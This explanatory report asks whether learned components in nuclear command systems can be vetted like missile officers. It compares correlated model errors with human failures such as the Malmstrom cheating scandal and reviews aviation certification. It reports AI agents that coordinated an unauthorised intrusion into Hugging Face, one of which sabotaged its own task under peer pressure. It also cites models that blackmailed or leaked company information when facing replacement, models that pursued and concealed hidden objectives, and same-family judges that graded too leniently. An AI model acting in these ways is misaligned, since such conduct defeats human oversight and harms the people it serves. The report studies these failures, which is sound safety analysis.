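Two learned components may be more alike than two students. Yan and colleagues' two image classifiers differed only in their random starting values. Each was wrong on 21.7 per cent of the pictures, and they disagreed on 10.4 per cent. They must therefore have been wrong together on at least 16.5 per cent of the pictures, so each shared at least three-quarters of its mistakes with the other. Training A a second time would therefore produce a poor partner for it.

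Language models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance. On another, with more options per question, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

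Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also agreed more often, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. In one case, a model from Google and one from a company called Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models, so a buyer who chose both for variety might have ended up with two nearly identical models.

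These figures measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, which is not the same as β. They still matter for a pair of checkers, because if both are wrong in different ways, their disagreement at least alerts an officer. To estimate β, the owners need to know how often both models are wrong, whether or not their answers match. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the correlation between models' errors for 15 recent models on a mixture of tests. The average was 0.53 for two models from the same company and 0.46 for two from different companies. If two models each get 10 per cent of questions wrong, a correlation of 0.46 means that both are wrong on about 5 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if their errors were independent.

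Chen also gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on the same 17 problems (5.2 per cent), more than twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. That is a small number of problems, and a few could be errors in the answer key. Even so, no vote among the models could have produced the right answer to a problem they all got wrong.

Other studies have also found limited benefit from larger groups of models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 30 rough numerical estimates from different models were worth only about 1.65 independent ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of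 the questions, but the majority vote did not always select it.

Some questions are hard for everyone, which is part of the explanation, but Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, doubt that it is the main one. They compared 130 models, using a measure that subtracts the agreement two models would reach by chance given their accuracy. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers, while harder questions raised the similarity only slightly. A preliminary analysis suggested that an unusual network design may not reduce the similarity much either.

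Goel and colleagues leave the cause open. Shared training data is a likely cause, because developers train on much of the same public text, with the same errors and gaps, and some also train on the output of other companies' models. Developers' training methods are similar too, so two networks trained on data with the same accidental pattern will probably both learn to use it.

Component A's owners would have trouble preventing two classifiers from making the same mistakes. Two suppliers could design their classifiers separately, but both would need examples of nuclear attacks, and those come from simulations. If the simulator makes missile exhaust a little too bright, both classifiers may learn to expect that brightness and miss the same real launch. An adversary's small alteration to the input may also fool both, since an alteration that fools one network often fools another.

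Two separately built classifiers would be better protected against a dishonest supplier than two copies of A. A backdoor in A affects every copy, but an attacker would usually have to compromise both suppliers to control both separately built classifiers. This protection is weaker for B, because a few hundred poisoned documents on the public web could end up in several companies' training data.

Similar mistakes also make a model too lenient when it checks another's work. Goel and colleagues asked models to mark written answers without an answer key. A large Qwen model judged 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct, and 67 per cent of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model had scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. B's owners could easily get a flattering report on its summaries if they chose a checker from the same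 family.

### Measuring the overlap

The owners of two classifiers can measure how often both fail on the same input. If each classifier misses one launch in 1,000, each will miss about 3,000 of 3 million simulated launches. Independent classifiers would share about three of those misses. If 10 per cent of each classifier's misses had a common cause (a β of 10 per cent), they would share about 300. The difference would be obvious after a few minutes of computing, but nobody could put two officers through enough scenarios to see it.

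This works for claims of moderate reliability, which mass testing can support. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, at much higher levels, experiments can't justify assuming independence. The measurement also applies only to the conditions in the test. Two classifiers might share few mistakes on clear simulated data but many more when an enemy is jamming the sensors, and the result would not reflect the jamming or the simulator's faults.

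Knowing how much the checkers' errors overlap also helps in deciding how many of them must agree before an alert. Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that correlated errors can change the best threshold. They analysed 174,384 yes-or-no votes by 28 language models. A calculation that included the correlations predicted the losses from the groups' mistakes considerably better than one that assumed the errors were independent.

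### When people fail together

People share causes of failure too. In January 2014, the US Air Force disclosed that missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had been cheating on their monthly proficiency tests. Some had texted the answers to others, and some knew about the cheating but did not report it. By the end of the month, the Air Force had implicated 92 officers, about half of those on the base's launch crews. Investigators came across the cheating during a separate drug investigation.

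The officers' behaviour had a common cause. The pass mark was 90 per cent, but many believed they needed a perfect score to be promoted. The PRP had vetted them individually, and each had a duty to report colleagues. Neither safeguard worked well against a practice that much of the unit had come to accept.

The two-person rule depends on each member of a team being willing to report the other, and in the cheating scandal at Malmstrom this willingness was missing on a large scale. A β of zero would be far too optimistic for people who train together, want the same promotions and answer to the same commander. Still, cheating on a written test doesn't show that an officer would mishandle a weapon, and the scandal is not evidence that two officers would have launched a missile without orders.

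Even so, about half the officers were not implicated. If the Air Force had formed two-person crews at random, about 77 per cent of them would have had at least one officer who was not implicated. But if A has a fault, both copies in every pair have it.

A second source of evidence can be more valuable than a second person. In November 1979, officers rejected a simulated attack that appeared on their displays because satellites and radars showed no missiles. With only the displays to go on, more officers might not have helped. For the same reason, A's owners would probably gain more from a second classifier that uses radar data than from one that uses the same infrared readings.

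### The July 2026 incident

Two checkers can also lose their independence by communicating. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the computer-security skills of its agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with software tools. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents were running in separate sandboxes, or closed-off computing environments. OpenAI intended them to have no contact with each other.

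METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how AI agents used an unauthorised message board to coordinate an intrusion lasting several days into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had invited METR, a research organisation, to investigate. About 700 of the agents took part in the intrusion, and InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) says that together they pursued goals they could not have achieved individually.

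Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes an agent whose written reasoning included a line about obeying the collective. The agent first tried to delay, then apparently let other agents persuade it to try an experiment that would make its own attempt at the task fail. A second officer who gave in like this would do little to check the first.

The incident shows that running agents on separate machines doesn't make them independent, but it doesn't provide a value for β. Once the agents were exchanging messages, their decisions were no longer separate trials, so 700 out of 1,200 doesn't estimate the chance that any one agent would have joined the intrusion on its own. The roughly 500 agents that stayed out don't show independence either, since they may have had different tasks or never received the relevant messages.

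Component A couldn't do anything like that, because it only produces one of four labels. Two copies of B might influence each other in a more ordinary way, through the archive they search. If B's summaries are added to it, one copy may read the other's mistake and repeat it, and a commander would then see two summaries that appear to confirm each other. The owners could prevent this by keeping B's summaries out of the archive or marking them clearly as B's work.

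The investigators had a similar problem with their own work. The agents had left too much material for three people to read in the time available, so the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the intrusion. Mother Jones reports that the investigators noticed no lies in the model's analysis but weren't confident they would have detected any.

### One repair for every copy

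The same uniformity makes faults easier to find and repair. Suppose twenty warning centres use A, and one kind of harmless event causes a false alarm at each centre about once in 20 years. The first alarm will probably come within a year or so. After the owners correct the fault and test the new version, they can install it at all twenty centres on the same day and check each copy by its hash. Instructors would have to teach the same lesson to every crew of officers, and then to each new crew that replaced them.

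This is most useful for false alarms, which happen one by one and give the owners time to respond. But if A can't recognise a new type of missile, all twenty centres could miss it in the same attack.

A bad repair spreads just as quickly. The owners could limit the damage by installing a new version at one or two centres first and running the old version beside it for a few weeks. An analyst would review any record on which the two disagreed, and might catch errors that the new version introduced before the other centres installed it.

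## What does personnel vetting rely on that a model lacks?

The missile officers who cheated at Malmstrom had careers to lose and a duty to report each other. The PRP depends on both, although it has no measure of how strongly either will influence a particular officer. It also depends on allegiance and on people's ability to doubt an order or an alarm. A learned component has none of these in the ordinary sense, so its owners have to work out what each contributes to safety and whether something else could replace it.

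### A career and liberty to lose

Once a reviewing official approves a decertification, the officer loses the post and the decision goes on a permanent record. Outside the programme, military courts can imprison someone who sells codes or disobeys orders. These consequences work mostly as deterrents, because an officer offered a bribe knows what will happen if anyone finds out.

Expected consequences can't influence how a frozen model behaves. What Component A's owners plan to do about the last gas flare won't affect how it labels the next one.

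A threat written into Component B's instructions could affect its output, but it might provoke harmful behavior rather than deter it. *Spilling the Beans* (Li, Phuong and Tan, 2025) cites experiments in which language models took harmful actions, such as blackmail or leaking company information, when they faced replacement.

Responsibility therefore has to rest with people. Under the PRP, the Department of Defense makes the commander "exclusively accountable" for deciding who is fit for duty. A reviewing official must also screen and certify each certifying official, whose own post is classed at the same level as the most sensitive one in the unit.

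Responsibility for Component A is spread among the people who labelled the data, wrote the training program, approved the test results and installed the file. If A misses a launch, each of them can reasonably blame someone else. The owners could name one official to answer for each version, whose career would be at stake if the approval was careless. But that official would have to understand the evidence well enough to refuse approval, and few commanders have ever trained a network, whereas an official who certifies people can draw on a lifetime's experience of them.

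### Allegiance

The PRP requires allegiance to the United States but has no test for it, so officials infer it from the background investigation and from years of observation. Allegiance matters most in situations that no rule covers and when someone offers an officer a good reason to change sides.

A model works for whoever runs it. A stolen copy of A would label sensor data as accurately for a foreign government as for the United States, and the thieves could use it to search in private for small changes to the data that switch the label from "missile launch" to "natural source". A unit soon notices when an officer defects, but a model's owners may never discover the theft because copying a file leaves the original in place.

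An attacker might need only to change Component B's standing instructions. Li and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 ordinary jobs with a second, hidden objective in its instructions. In one, the model had to book flights for conference visitors, and the hidden objective was to use only American Airlines, although its flights cost far more. Depending on the task, the model achieved the hidden objective in 45 to 100 per cent of runs. These results show that control over B's instructions matters a great deal, but not how often a model would refuse such an order, because the researchers deliberately picked objectives that models could achieve. B's owners could apply a version of the two-person rule to any change in the instructions, and the two people's allegiance would then be what counts.

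The PRP also asks for a positive attitude toward nuclear weapons duty. The nearest equivalent in a language model is probably its willingness to do the work. Commercial developers train their models to refuse some requests about weapons, and such a model might refuse to summarise a report on targets. Its owners could have the refusals removed, but this can alter other behaviour, including the model's statements about itself.

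### Reporting one's own misconduct

Nobody knows how often PRP members report themselves and their colleagues as required. The cheating at Malmstrom and the killings by men from the Bangor submarine base suggest that colleagues, at least, often keep quiet. Researchers have begun to measure self-reporting in models.

Li and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to keep its hidden objective secret, let it finish the task and then asked whether it had one. At first, the model never admitted that it did. They then fine-tuned it on 770 short exchanges in which an assistant answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether the answer was right. None of these exchanges involved a hidden objective.

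After this training, the model nearly always admitted to its hidden objective when asked directly. Its F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives found with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98 out of 1. When asked follow-up questions, the model revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details, depending on the task.

The training didn't improve the model's behavior, since the model pursued the hidden objectives as successfully as before. Another drawback was that the researchers deliberately taught the model to get some questions wrong. Each hidden objective was also written in the instructions, where the model could refer to it. A backdoor planted during training may leave no written objective for the model to report.

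OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking that gives its answer and then, on request, writes a separate "confession". The confession lists the instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether the answer followed them, and notes any doubtful points. During training, a second model scores the confession only for honesty, and the score does not affect the reward for the answer.

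In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model put a word count after each sentence, but some counts were false. In its confession, it acknowledged that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), compare this to an anonymous tip line. The model can turn itself in and collect a reward for doing so, while still keeping the reward for the original misbehaviour. The PRP can't offer officers the same terms. An officer who reports a drink-driving arrest will at least be suspended, even when the official admires the officer's honesty.

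In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of cases. That appears to be a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model had misbehaved in 40 per cent of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to 11 per cent of its misbehaviour. OpenAI calls the work a proof of concept and says that confessions reveal bad behaviour but don't prevent it.

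Almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as ambiguous instructions or a mistake the model hadn't recognised. This is reassuring about deliberate deception, but it offers little reassurance about Component B's most worrying failure, which is leaving out a report because it has learned to treat that kind of source as unimportant. B probably wouldn't list that omission as a mistake.

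*Being honest in confessions is the path of least resistance*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, raises a related objection. A false assurance that nothing is wrong can be as hard to check as the answer itself. An analyst verifying B's clean confession would have to go back to the source documents, which is the work B was supposed to save.

### Reporting an internal state

An officer can also say "I'm not thinking straight today" before making a mistake. Researchers have tested whether a language model can report something comparable about its own processing.

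*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic that altered a model's internal activations while it was running. Lindsey found the pattern for a word such as "dust" by subtracting one set of activations from another, much as researchers find persona vectors. He then added the pattern to the model's activations during a different conversation and asked whether the model detected an injected thought. He counted a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the word, since otherwise it could have worked out the answer from its own text.

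Claude Opus 4.1 detected and correctly named the injected concept in about 20 per cent of trials under the best conditions. It gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, so the zero-failure bound puts the false-alarm rate below about 3 per cent. In one of the strange failures, after an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

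Explaining the experiment to the model seems to have helped. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 trials suggested awareness of the injected concept. That test is closer to what the PRP requires of an officer, who has to raise a problem without first being told what it might be. Lindsey also warns that the model may have made up much of the detail in its successful reports.

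*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) examines how this ability works in models with public parameters. In Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion parameters, some internal features make the model answer "no" by default. An injection can activate other features that suppress them, so the model can answer "yes". The version of Gemma without the later training that turns it into an assistant reported an injection in about 40 per cent of trials, whether or not there had been one.

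With a fairly weak injection, the assistant version detected 10.8 per cent of injections and gave no false alarms. A "yes" from it is therefore strong evidence, but a "no" is worth very little. Suppose B had the same rates and its owners thought there was a 10 per cent chance that someone had tampered with its activations. If B denied noticing anything, that chance would fall only to

(0.1 × 0.892) / (0.1 × 0.892 + 0.9 × 1) ≈ 9 per cent

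The researchers then removed the internal direction that makes the model refuse requests. Detection rose to 63.8 per cent and false alarms to 7.3 per cent. At those rates, a "no" would lower the owners' estimate from 10 to about 4 per cent, while a "yes" would raise it to only 49 per cent. Removing refusals would also make B more likely to follow harmful instructions. Adding a small trained adjustment to the model instead raised detection by 75 percentage points without increasing false alarms, so the ability may improve quickly.

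These experiments used artificial disturbances, and it isn't clear how well the results apply to a backdoor or to drift in long conversations. Component A can't be tested this way because it has only four labels and no way to describe its own condition, so a separate monitor has to report on it.

### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm

In the best-known example of a person doubting an alarm, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow early on 26 September 1983 when a siren sounded and the word "launch" appeared on a large screen. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), the computers gave the alert the highest level of reliability, then reported four more missiles. Petrov telephoned army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

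He doubted the alert for several reasons. Radar operators told him they could see no missiles, although the protocol required him to rely on the computer readouts. He was also suspicious because the alert was so clear. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he wasn't sure that a real one could have passed them all in those conditions. According to Kania's *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* (2018), he also expected a real American attack to involve far more than a few missiles.

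Engineers could give Component A some of this reasoning by supplying it with radar data or adding a rule that flags any attack with fewer than ten missiles as doubtful. Petrov's suspicion of a result that looked too good would be harder to add, because a clear signal only raises A's confidence score. Somebody would have had to foresee that kind of error before the system entered service.

Petrov's judgment is easy to overrate. Kania calls it a guess based on gut instinct, and Petrov later put the odds at 50-50. If he meant that literally, he accepted an even chance of reporting a real attack as a malfunction, an error rate that no certifier would approve in a classifier.

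His success is also weak evidence that he could tell false alarms from real ones. A rule that dismissed every warning of a nuclear missile attack would have been right every time so far, but would be useless in a real attack. To know whether an officer's doubt is reliable, we would have to see the same officer believe a true alarm, and none has ever occurred.

It isn't certain that Petrov prevented a war either. Several higher command centres would have assessed the alarm after him, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to retaliate after nuclear weapons had exploded on their territory. He was no less courageous for this, because he couldn't be sure what his superiors would do.

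Vetting doesn't deserve the credit for Petrov's decision not to raise the alarm, either. Petrov told the BBC that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others had learned to give and obey orders. He believed that anyone else on shift would have raised the alarm. He was giving his opinion thirty years later, about colleagues who never faced the choice. But if he was right, the Soviet selection process had approved a whole team, and only one of them would have made the decision people now praise the process for.

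The PRP might not have done better. It looks for sound judgment and the ability to adapt in an emergency, but it also counts unwillingness to follow rules against a person. Petrov's decision showed all three. His superiors reprimanded him, though officially for mistakes in the logbook.

A frozen model's response would at least not depend on who was on duty. If one officer in five would have doubted that alarm, the Soviet Union had protection on one shift in five. Component A would respond to the same readings in the same way on every shift, so its owners could find out beforehand what it would do, but a wrong response would also be repeated on every shift.

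Installing A could also weaken the judgment of the officers who work with it. Kania describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's recommendation. In 1988, the USS Vincennes's Aegis system wrongly identified an Iranian airliner as a fighter, and the crew trusted the system too much to challenge it and shot the airliner down. In 2003, too much trust in the US Army's Patriot air defence system contributed to two attacks on friendly forces. A watch officer who has seen A give the right label a thousand times may find it harder than Petrov did to ignore the next one.

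### Privacy and due process

A model also has some advantages over a person. It doesn't drink, lose sleep or gamble, so most of the PRP's nine suitability factors have no direct counterpart. Two factors, security violations and misuse of information technology, apply almost literally to a language model with software tools. The manual's examples of misuse include unauthorised entry into a computer system, which OpenAI's agents committed against Hugging Face in July 2026.

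Owners can also examine a model more freely than the military can examine its own members. People in the PRP agree to let officials see certain medical, police, employment and credit records, but some details stay private. If someone seeks treatment after a personal trauma, the clinician must tell the certifying official the diagnosis and the treatment but may not reveal what happened. If a victim of sexual assault chooses confidential reporting and needs a temporary suspension from duty, the clinician can arrange it without telling the official about the assault.

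Such rules keep some relevant facts from the person who has to judge. They probably also make people more willing to see a doctor, which makes the programme more likely to learn of a problem. Examining a model does not depend on such willingness. Component A's owners can examine it and its records at any time without asking permission. If B comes from a commercial supplier, trade secrets may restrict what they can see. B's logs will also contain commanders' questions and information about real people, whose privacy still needs protection.

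Due process also limits personnel vetting. The PRP requires written reasons and a review before someone loses certification, partly because a mistake can damage an innocent person's career. The owners of A can withdraw it on a vague suspicion without wronging an innocent person. This helps when dangerous cases are rare and most suspicions turn out to be unfounded.

But a review can also catch mistakes, because the reviewing official can ask an accused officer for an explanation and may learn that the evidence was wrong. A model can't point out that the satellite was faulty on the day it performed badly. Unless its owners have an engineer look for such explanations, they might remove a sound component just when the officers have come to depend on it.

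### Treating machines as people

A 2021 study commissioned by ONR, Britain's nuclear regulator, tried applying the regulator's human-factors principles for plant operators directly to machine learning. It assumed that machine learning had completely replaced the operators. Its examples included an autonomous inspection robot and a system that advises on decisions. The table shows how some of the principles translated.

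| Idea from human factors | Meaning for a machine |
|---|---|
| Fatigue | Perhaps a battery running out, since loss of concentration is unlikely |
| Workload | Too many tasks, which may degrade the system's picture of its situation |
| Competence | Evidence from verification and testing, with later checks on performance |
| Fitness for duty | Procedures to establish that the system is suitable for a new task |
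| Enough qualified staff | Enough machines, including spares |
| Written procedures | Possibly monitors that assist or police the machine |

Workload is the most useful of these for the two components. A might label one event a minute well but fall behind when 500 arrive together. B might summarise 20 reports accurately but leave things out when given 200. The owners can measure both effects by increasing the load until performance drops, and the study suggests that a system should give warning before it reaches that limit.

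The study described these translations as speculative but useful for prompting discussion, for instance about adding signs that a robot can easily detect. It concluded that similar engineering-based principles might be more appropriate in an actual analysis. The table shows why, since nearly every human term became an ordinary engineering requirement. However, according to the study, a human comparison might become more helpful for very autonomous systems, particularly one that replaced a person with a specific qualification or a management role. Component B is closer to that description than any of the study's examples.

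One of the principles is that designers should minimise dependence on human action for keeping a plant safe. This also conflicts with the lesson people usually draw from Petrov. ONR's study suggests the principle may rest on a hidden assumption that engineered systems are more trustworthy than people, which may not hold for machine learning.

The exercise covered fatigue, competence and workload, but not loyalty or honesty. The regulator covers staff trustworthiness in a separate set of security principles. The study suggested that these principles could also be interpreted for machine learning, but did not include such an interpretation.

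## Should a learned component be vetted like a person, certified like software, or kept out?

ONR's study applied principles for human operators to machines and produced mostly engineering requirements. Some proposals would still have authorities license learned components as they do operators. Aviation regulators treat these components as software and add rules about how developers train them. Other proposals would ban them from NC3, or allow them only where a mistake would do little harm.

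### Licensing a component like an operator

Goodloe grants that licensing seems reasonable for a component that takes over a person's job, because the skills and procedures that human candidates must master are often well documented, so much of the exam already exists. Licensing also avoids the hardest problem in software certification, which is formally defining good performance. The armed forces, for example, certify watch officers without a formal definition of a good watch officer.

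Goodloe objects that a licence also depends on maturity and apprenticeship, and nobody adequately understands what either contributes. An authority that copied only the exam would leave out requirements whose value it can't estimate.

Authorities rely on apprenticeship in people without understanding how it works, but they have some evidence that it does, because they have watched many apprentices go on to become operators. They have no such record for learned components, which weakens any argument for licensing them by analogy with apprenticeship.

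The owners of component A, the early-warning classifier, could still put it through something like an apprenticeship. They would run it in the warning centre for two years with its labels hidden from the officers, then compare the labels with what the events turned out to be. Hart and Goldwater counted 147 threat conferences in 18 months, and at that rate A would face about 196 serious events in two years. If it labelled all of them correctly, the zero-failure bound would put its error rate on such events below about 1.5 per cent. Almost certainly none of the events would be an attack, so the trial would show little about missed launches. It would, however, test A on events that nobody had chosen and that could not have been in its training data.

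Component B, which summarises intelligence, might gain more from this, because people have to check its work by hand anyway. A senior analyst who spent half an hour each working day checking one summary against its sources would cover about 250 in a year. If none had a serious omission, the upper limit on the rate of serious omissions would be 1.2 per cent, a modest claim but one based on real work. A mentor also sees how a trainee responds to correction, but a frozen B doesn't respond to it. If the analyst finds a fault and the owners retrain B, the retrained version is a new candidate and the year of checking starts again.

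According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) 2024 plan for AI safety warns against personifying AI and keeps accountability with the people who design and develop it. Licensing an AI system like a pilot could blur that accountability, because licensed pilots are accountable for their own mistakes.

### What aviation regulators accept

EASA, the European aviation regulator, asks for "learning assurance", which adds checks on training to the usual checks on requirements and code. Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, going down one side from requirements to code and up the other through the matching tests. EASA adds a second V for the learned part, making a W. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe the main demands on a developer:

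1. Set requirements for the data, and check that the data are complete, accurate, correctly labelled and suited to the conditions of use.
2. Train the model offline and record how each version came about.
3. Measure the model on independent data, and put a numerical limit on how far its performance could fall on new inputs.
4. Show that converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer has not degraded it.
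5. Give users enough explanation of its outputs to work with them, and add other safeguards where nobody can explain them fully.

The third demand is the hardest for a warning component to meet. Developers can put a tight limit on A's errors for records like those they tested, but a crisis would produce records of a different kind.

Regulators also restrict how much can depend on a learned component. Aviation grades each item by the worst effect of its failure: A (catastrophic), B (hazardous), C (major), D (minor) or E (no effect on safety). In 2025 EASA would not yet accept learned components at levels A or B. It also would not lower a component's level just because the component was a small part of a larger system.

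Two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), their committee's presentation to the FAA, describes a draft that goes no higher than level C and the equivalent levels for air traffic systems. Developers must first assess the hazards, and they can't use the standard if the result is level A or B. The first issue covers only models that are trained on labelled examples and do not adapt in service. It leaves out information security and human factors, so it would not help A's owners with backdoors or with officers who trust a label too readily.

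The committee gives caution about a new technology as its reason for the ceiling at level C. A shortage of computing for tests doesn't explain the ceiling. Aviation rules usually allow a major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours and a hazardous one about once in 10 million. By the zero-failure bound, 10,000 copies of a model could complete enough failure-free hours to meet the limit for major failures in 30 hours, and the limit for hazardous ones in about four months.

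The FAA has started at an even lower level, level D, with a small neural network built by Collins Aerospace, an avionics company. The network recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing an algorithm that needed far more computing. The FAA and Collins have agreed on the kinds of evidence that would show it complies with the rules. Engineers can presumably check its answers against the old algorithm's, which makes it the kind of case Goodloe recommends starting with.

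Neither Europe's rules nor the standard was final by autumn 2026. EASA published its first proposed rules in November 2025 and took comments until March. On 10 September, AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported that the agency had not yet responded to the comments, and that a second proposal would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA had also extended its guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may run with no person present.

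The joint standard has also been delayed. The committee received about 1,800 comments in the first SAE ballot, and in August 2025 it hoped to publish the standard in June 2026. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, gave a target of 31 December 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June, still listed the standard as under development.

Component B would fall outside the first issue because developers usually finish training such models with reinforcement learning. Component A fits the technical limits, but the hazard assessment might exclude it. No aviation level was written with nuclear war in mind, but level A is the closest. Component A's owners could argue for level C because an officer also sees the raw readings. They would then have to show how often officers catch the component's mistakes, which is a human-factors question.

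### Leveson's case for exclusion

Nancy Leveson, an MIT professor who has worked on the safety of complex systems for about 40 years, argues in *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019) that engineers' conservatism is the main reason false alarms in NC3 have never led to a loss. Her best example is the protection against accidental detonation. Engineers kept software out of it and used simple mechanical devices that block stray energy from reaching the detonators, need an arming signal that no accident is likely to produce, and fail safely in a fire or crash.

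She concludes from this that only the most rigorous methods belong in NC3, which rules out any technology that nobody can assure. She thinks this will include AI for the foreseeable future, even with better methods of analysis, and that people want AI mostly because it is fashionable.

She gives engineering a little too much credit for the past. In November 1979, officers rejected the false attack by checking the satellites and radars. But her other argument, that accidents can happen when every part works as specified, doesn't depend on that history and applies to both licensing and certification. The Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a burst of spurious signals as they unfolded, which was normal. Its programmers had been told that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the software shut down the engines in mid-air. Testing the legs and the software separately would have found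 nothing wrong.

Leveson's alternative is a method called STPA. Analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, list the commands each controller can give, and identify the circumstances in which each command would be dangerous. They then work out how those circumstances could arise. The US Missile Defense Agency used STPA on its missile defence system. In a fictional version of that system, used to illustrate the results, operators run tests with simulated interceptors. For a short interval when they switch to live ones, a command meant for the test could reach a live launch station. For Component A, analysts might start with the label "missile launch" appearing while a simulation is running and trace every route by which test data could reach the display.

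One reply to Leveson is that nobody can assure an officer to her standard either. The SPAR-H estimate was that a hurried, stressed officer has a one-in-five chance of a wrong diagnosis, and the method's numbers are uncertain. However, NC3 already depends on people and can manage without A. Adding A also changes how the officers work, so officers with A may not make fewer mistakes than officers alone.

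A better objection is that "AI" covers too much. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop record *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) states that the United States already uses "classic AI", which follows rules people wrote, to combine data for early warning. Engineers can write an actionable specification for such a program and for a few learned components. Leveson's reasoning would exclude the components for which nobody can write one, including the most important parts of A and B.

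She also accepts that keeping software out of critical functions will no longer be possible. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a learned component is worth its risks. The Federation's 2025 report recommends first asking whether a change of doctrine, a reorganisation or a simpler technology would do as well. If the aim is to give a president more time, for example, retiring missiles that an enemy could destroy in their silos would remove one reason to launch on warning. Under this approach, A's owners would have to show that A catches something the officers and existing software miss.

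### Sorting uses by risk

Most policy researchers want neither a general ban nor a general licence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Lin (2025) treats letting AI decide to launch as absurd and letting a word processor finish a typist's words as harmless. For the uses between these extremes, he offers six conditions, each of which reduces the risk. The table applies them to the two components.

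| Condition | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes do little harm | No | Only for routine summaries |
| Businesses use something similar | Partly, in image recognition | Yes |
| People have time to review the output | Minutes at most | Yes in peacetime, perhaps not in a crisis |
| There is a clear right answer | Yes, but no real attacks to test on | No |
| Work can continue without it | Yes, if officers keep practising | Yes, if analysts keep writing |
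| Someone can notice and limit the worst failures | Yes for false alarms, doubtful for missed launches | Doubtful, since omissions are hard to see |

Lin doesn't combine the conditions into a score, because they measure different things. He suggests that a use makes more sense the more of them it meets, but a simple count can mislead. In peacetime, B meets four of the six conditions but fails the one that would let its owners find out how good it is. Predictive maintenance, which forecasts when a part will wear out, does well on nearly all of them.

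Lin's example of the false alarm of November 1979 is less convincing. He thinks an AI that combined all the early-warning data would almost certainly have mistaken the alarm for a real attack, because a realistic training tape would supply all the sensor data too. But in the actual incident the satellites and radars showed no attack, so a component that read them directly might have rejected the alarm. His warning would apply to a simulation that also supplied satellite and radar data.

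Jill Hruby and Nina Miller took a similar approach in a 2021 paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. They weighed the benefits of AI in nuclear-weapon systems against its risks and called for research on fail-safe procedures for the most dangerous uses.

The Federation held a second meeting in February 2026, with more than 60 people from government, industry and research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) divides the possible uses into eight kinds:

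- research and development
- monitoring, including early warning
- advice to decision-makers
- war planning
- communications
- diagnostics and maintenance
- managing forces, which includes training and logistics
- directing forces, with automated launch at its far end

The participants saw research as one of the safer kinds and support for decisions as potentially an extreme risk.

The two meetings show how unstable such a grading can be. In 2025 the participants counted early warning as a low-stakes use, apparently with rule-based programs in mind. The 2026 report warns that using AI to combine early-warning data could make accidental error more likely. Component A could fit either grade, so the grade has to be given to a particular component in a particular job.

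Jobs also change after approval. The Federation's 2026 report proposes "firebreaks", which would require a new review, new tests and fresh authorisation before a tool approved for support work could be used for decisions. B's use could easily expand this way. Its owners might buy it for weekly background briefings, and a headquarters that likes them might start using B during a crisis. The PRP already has a similar rule, since a certificate covers one person in one kind of post.

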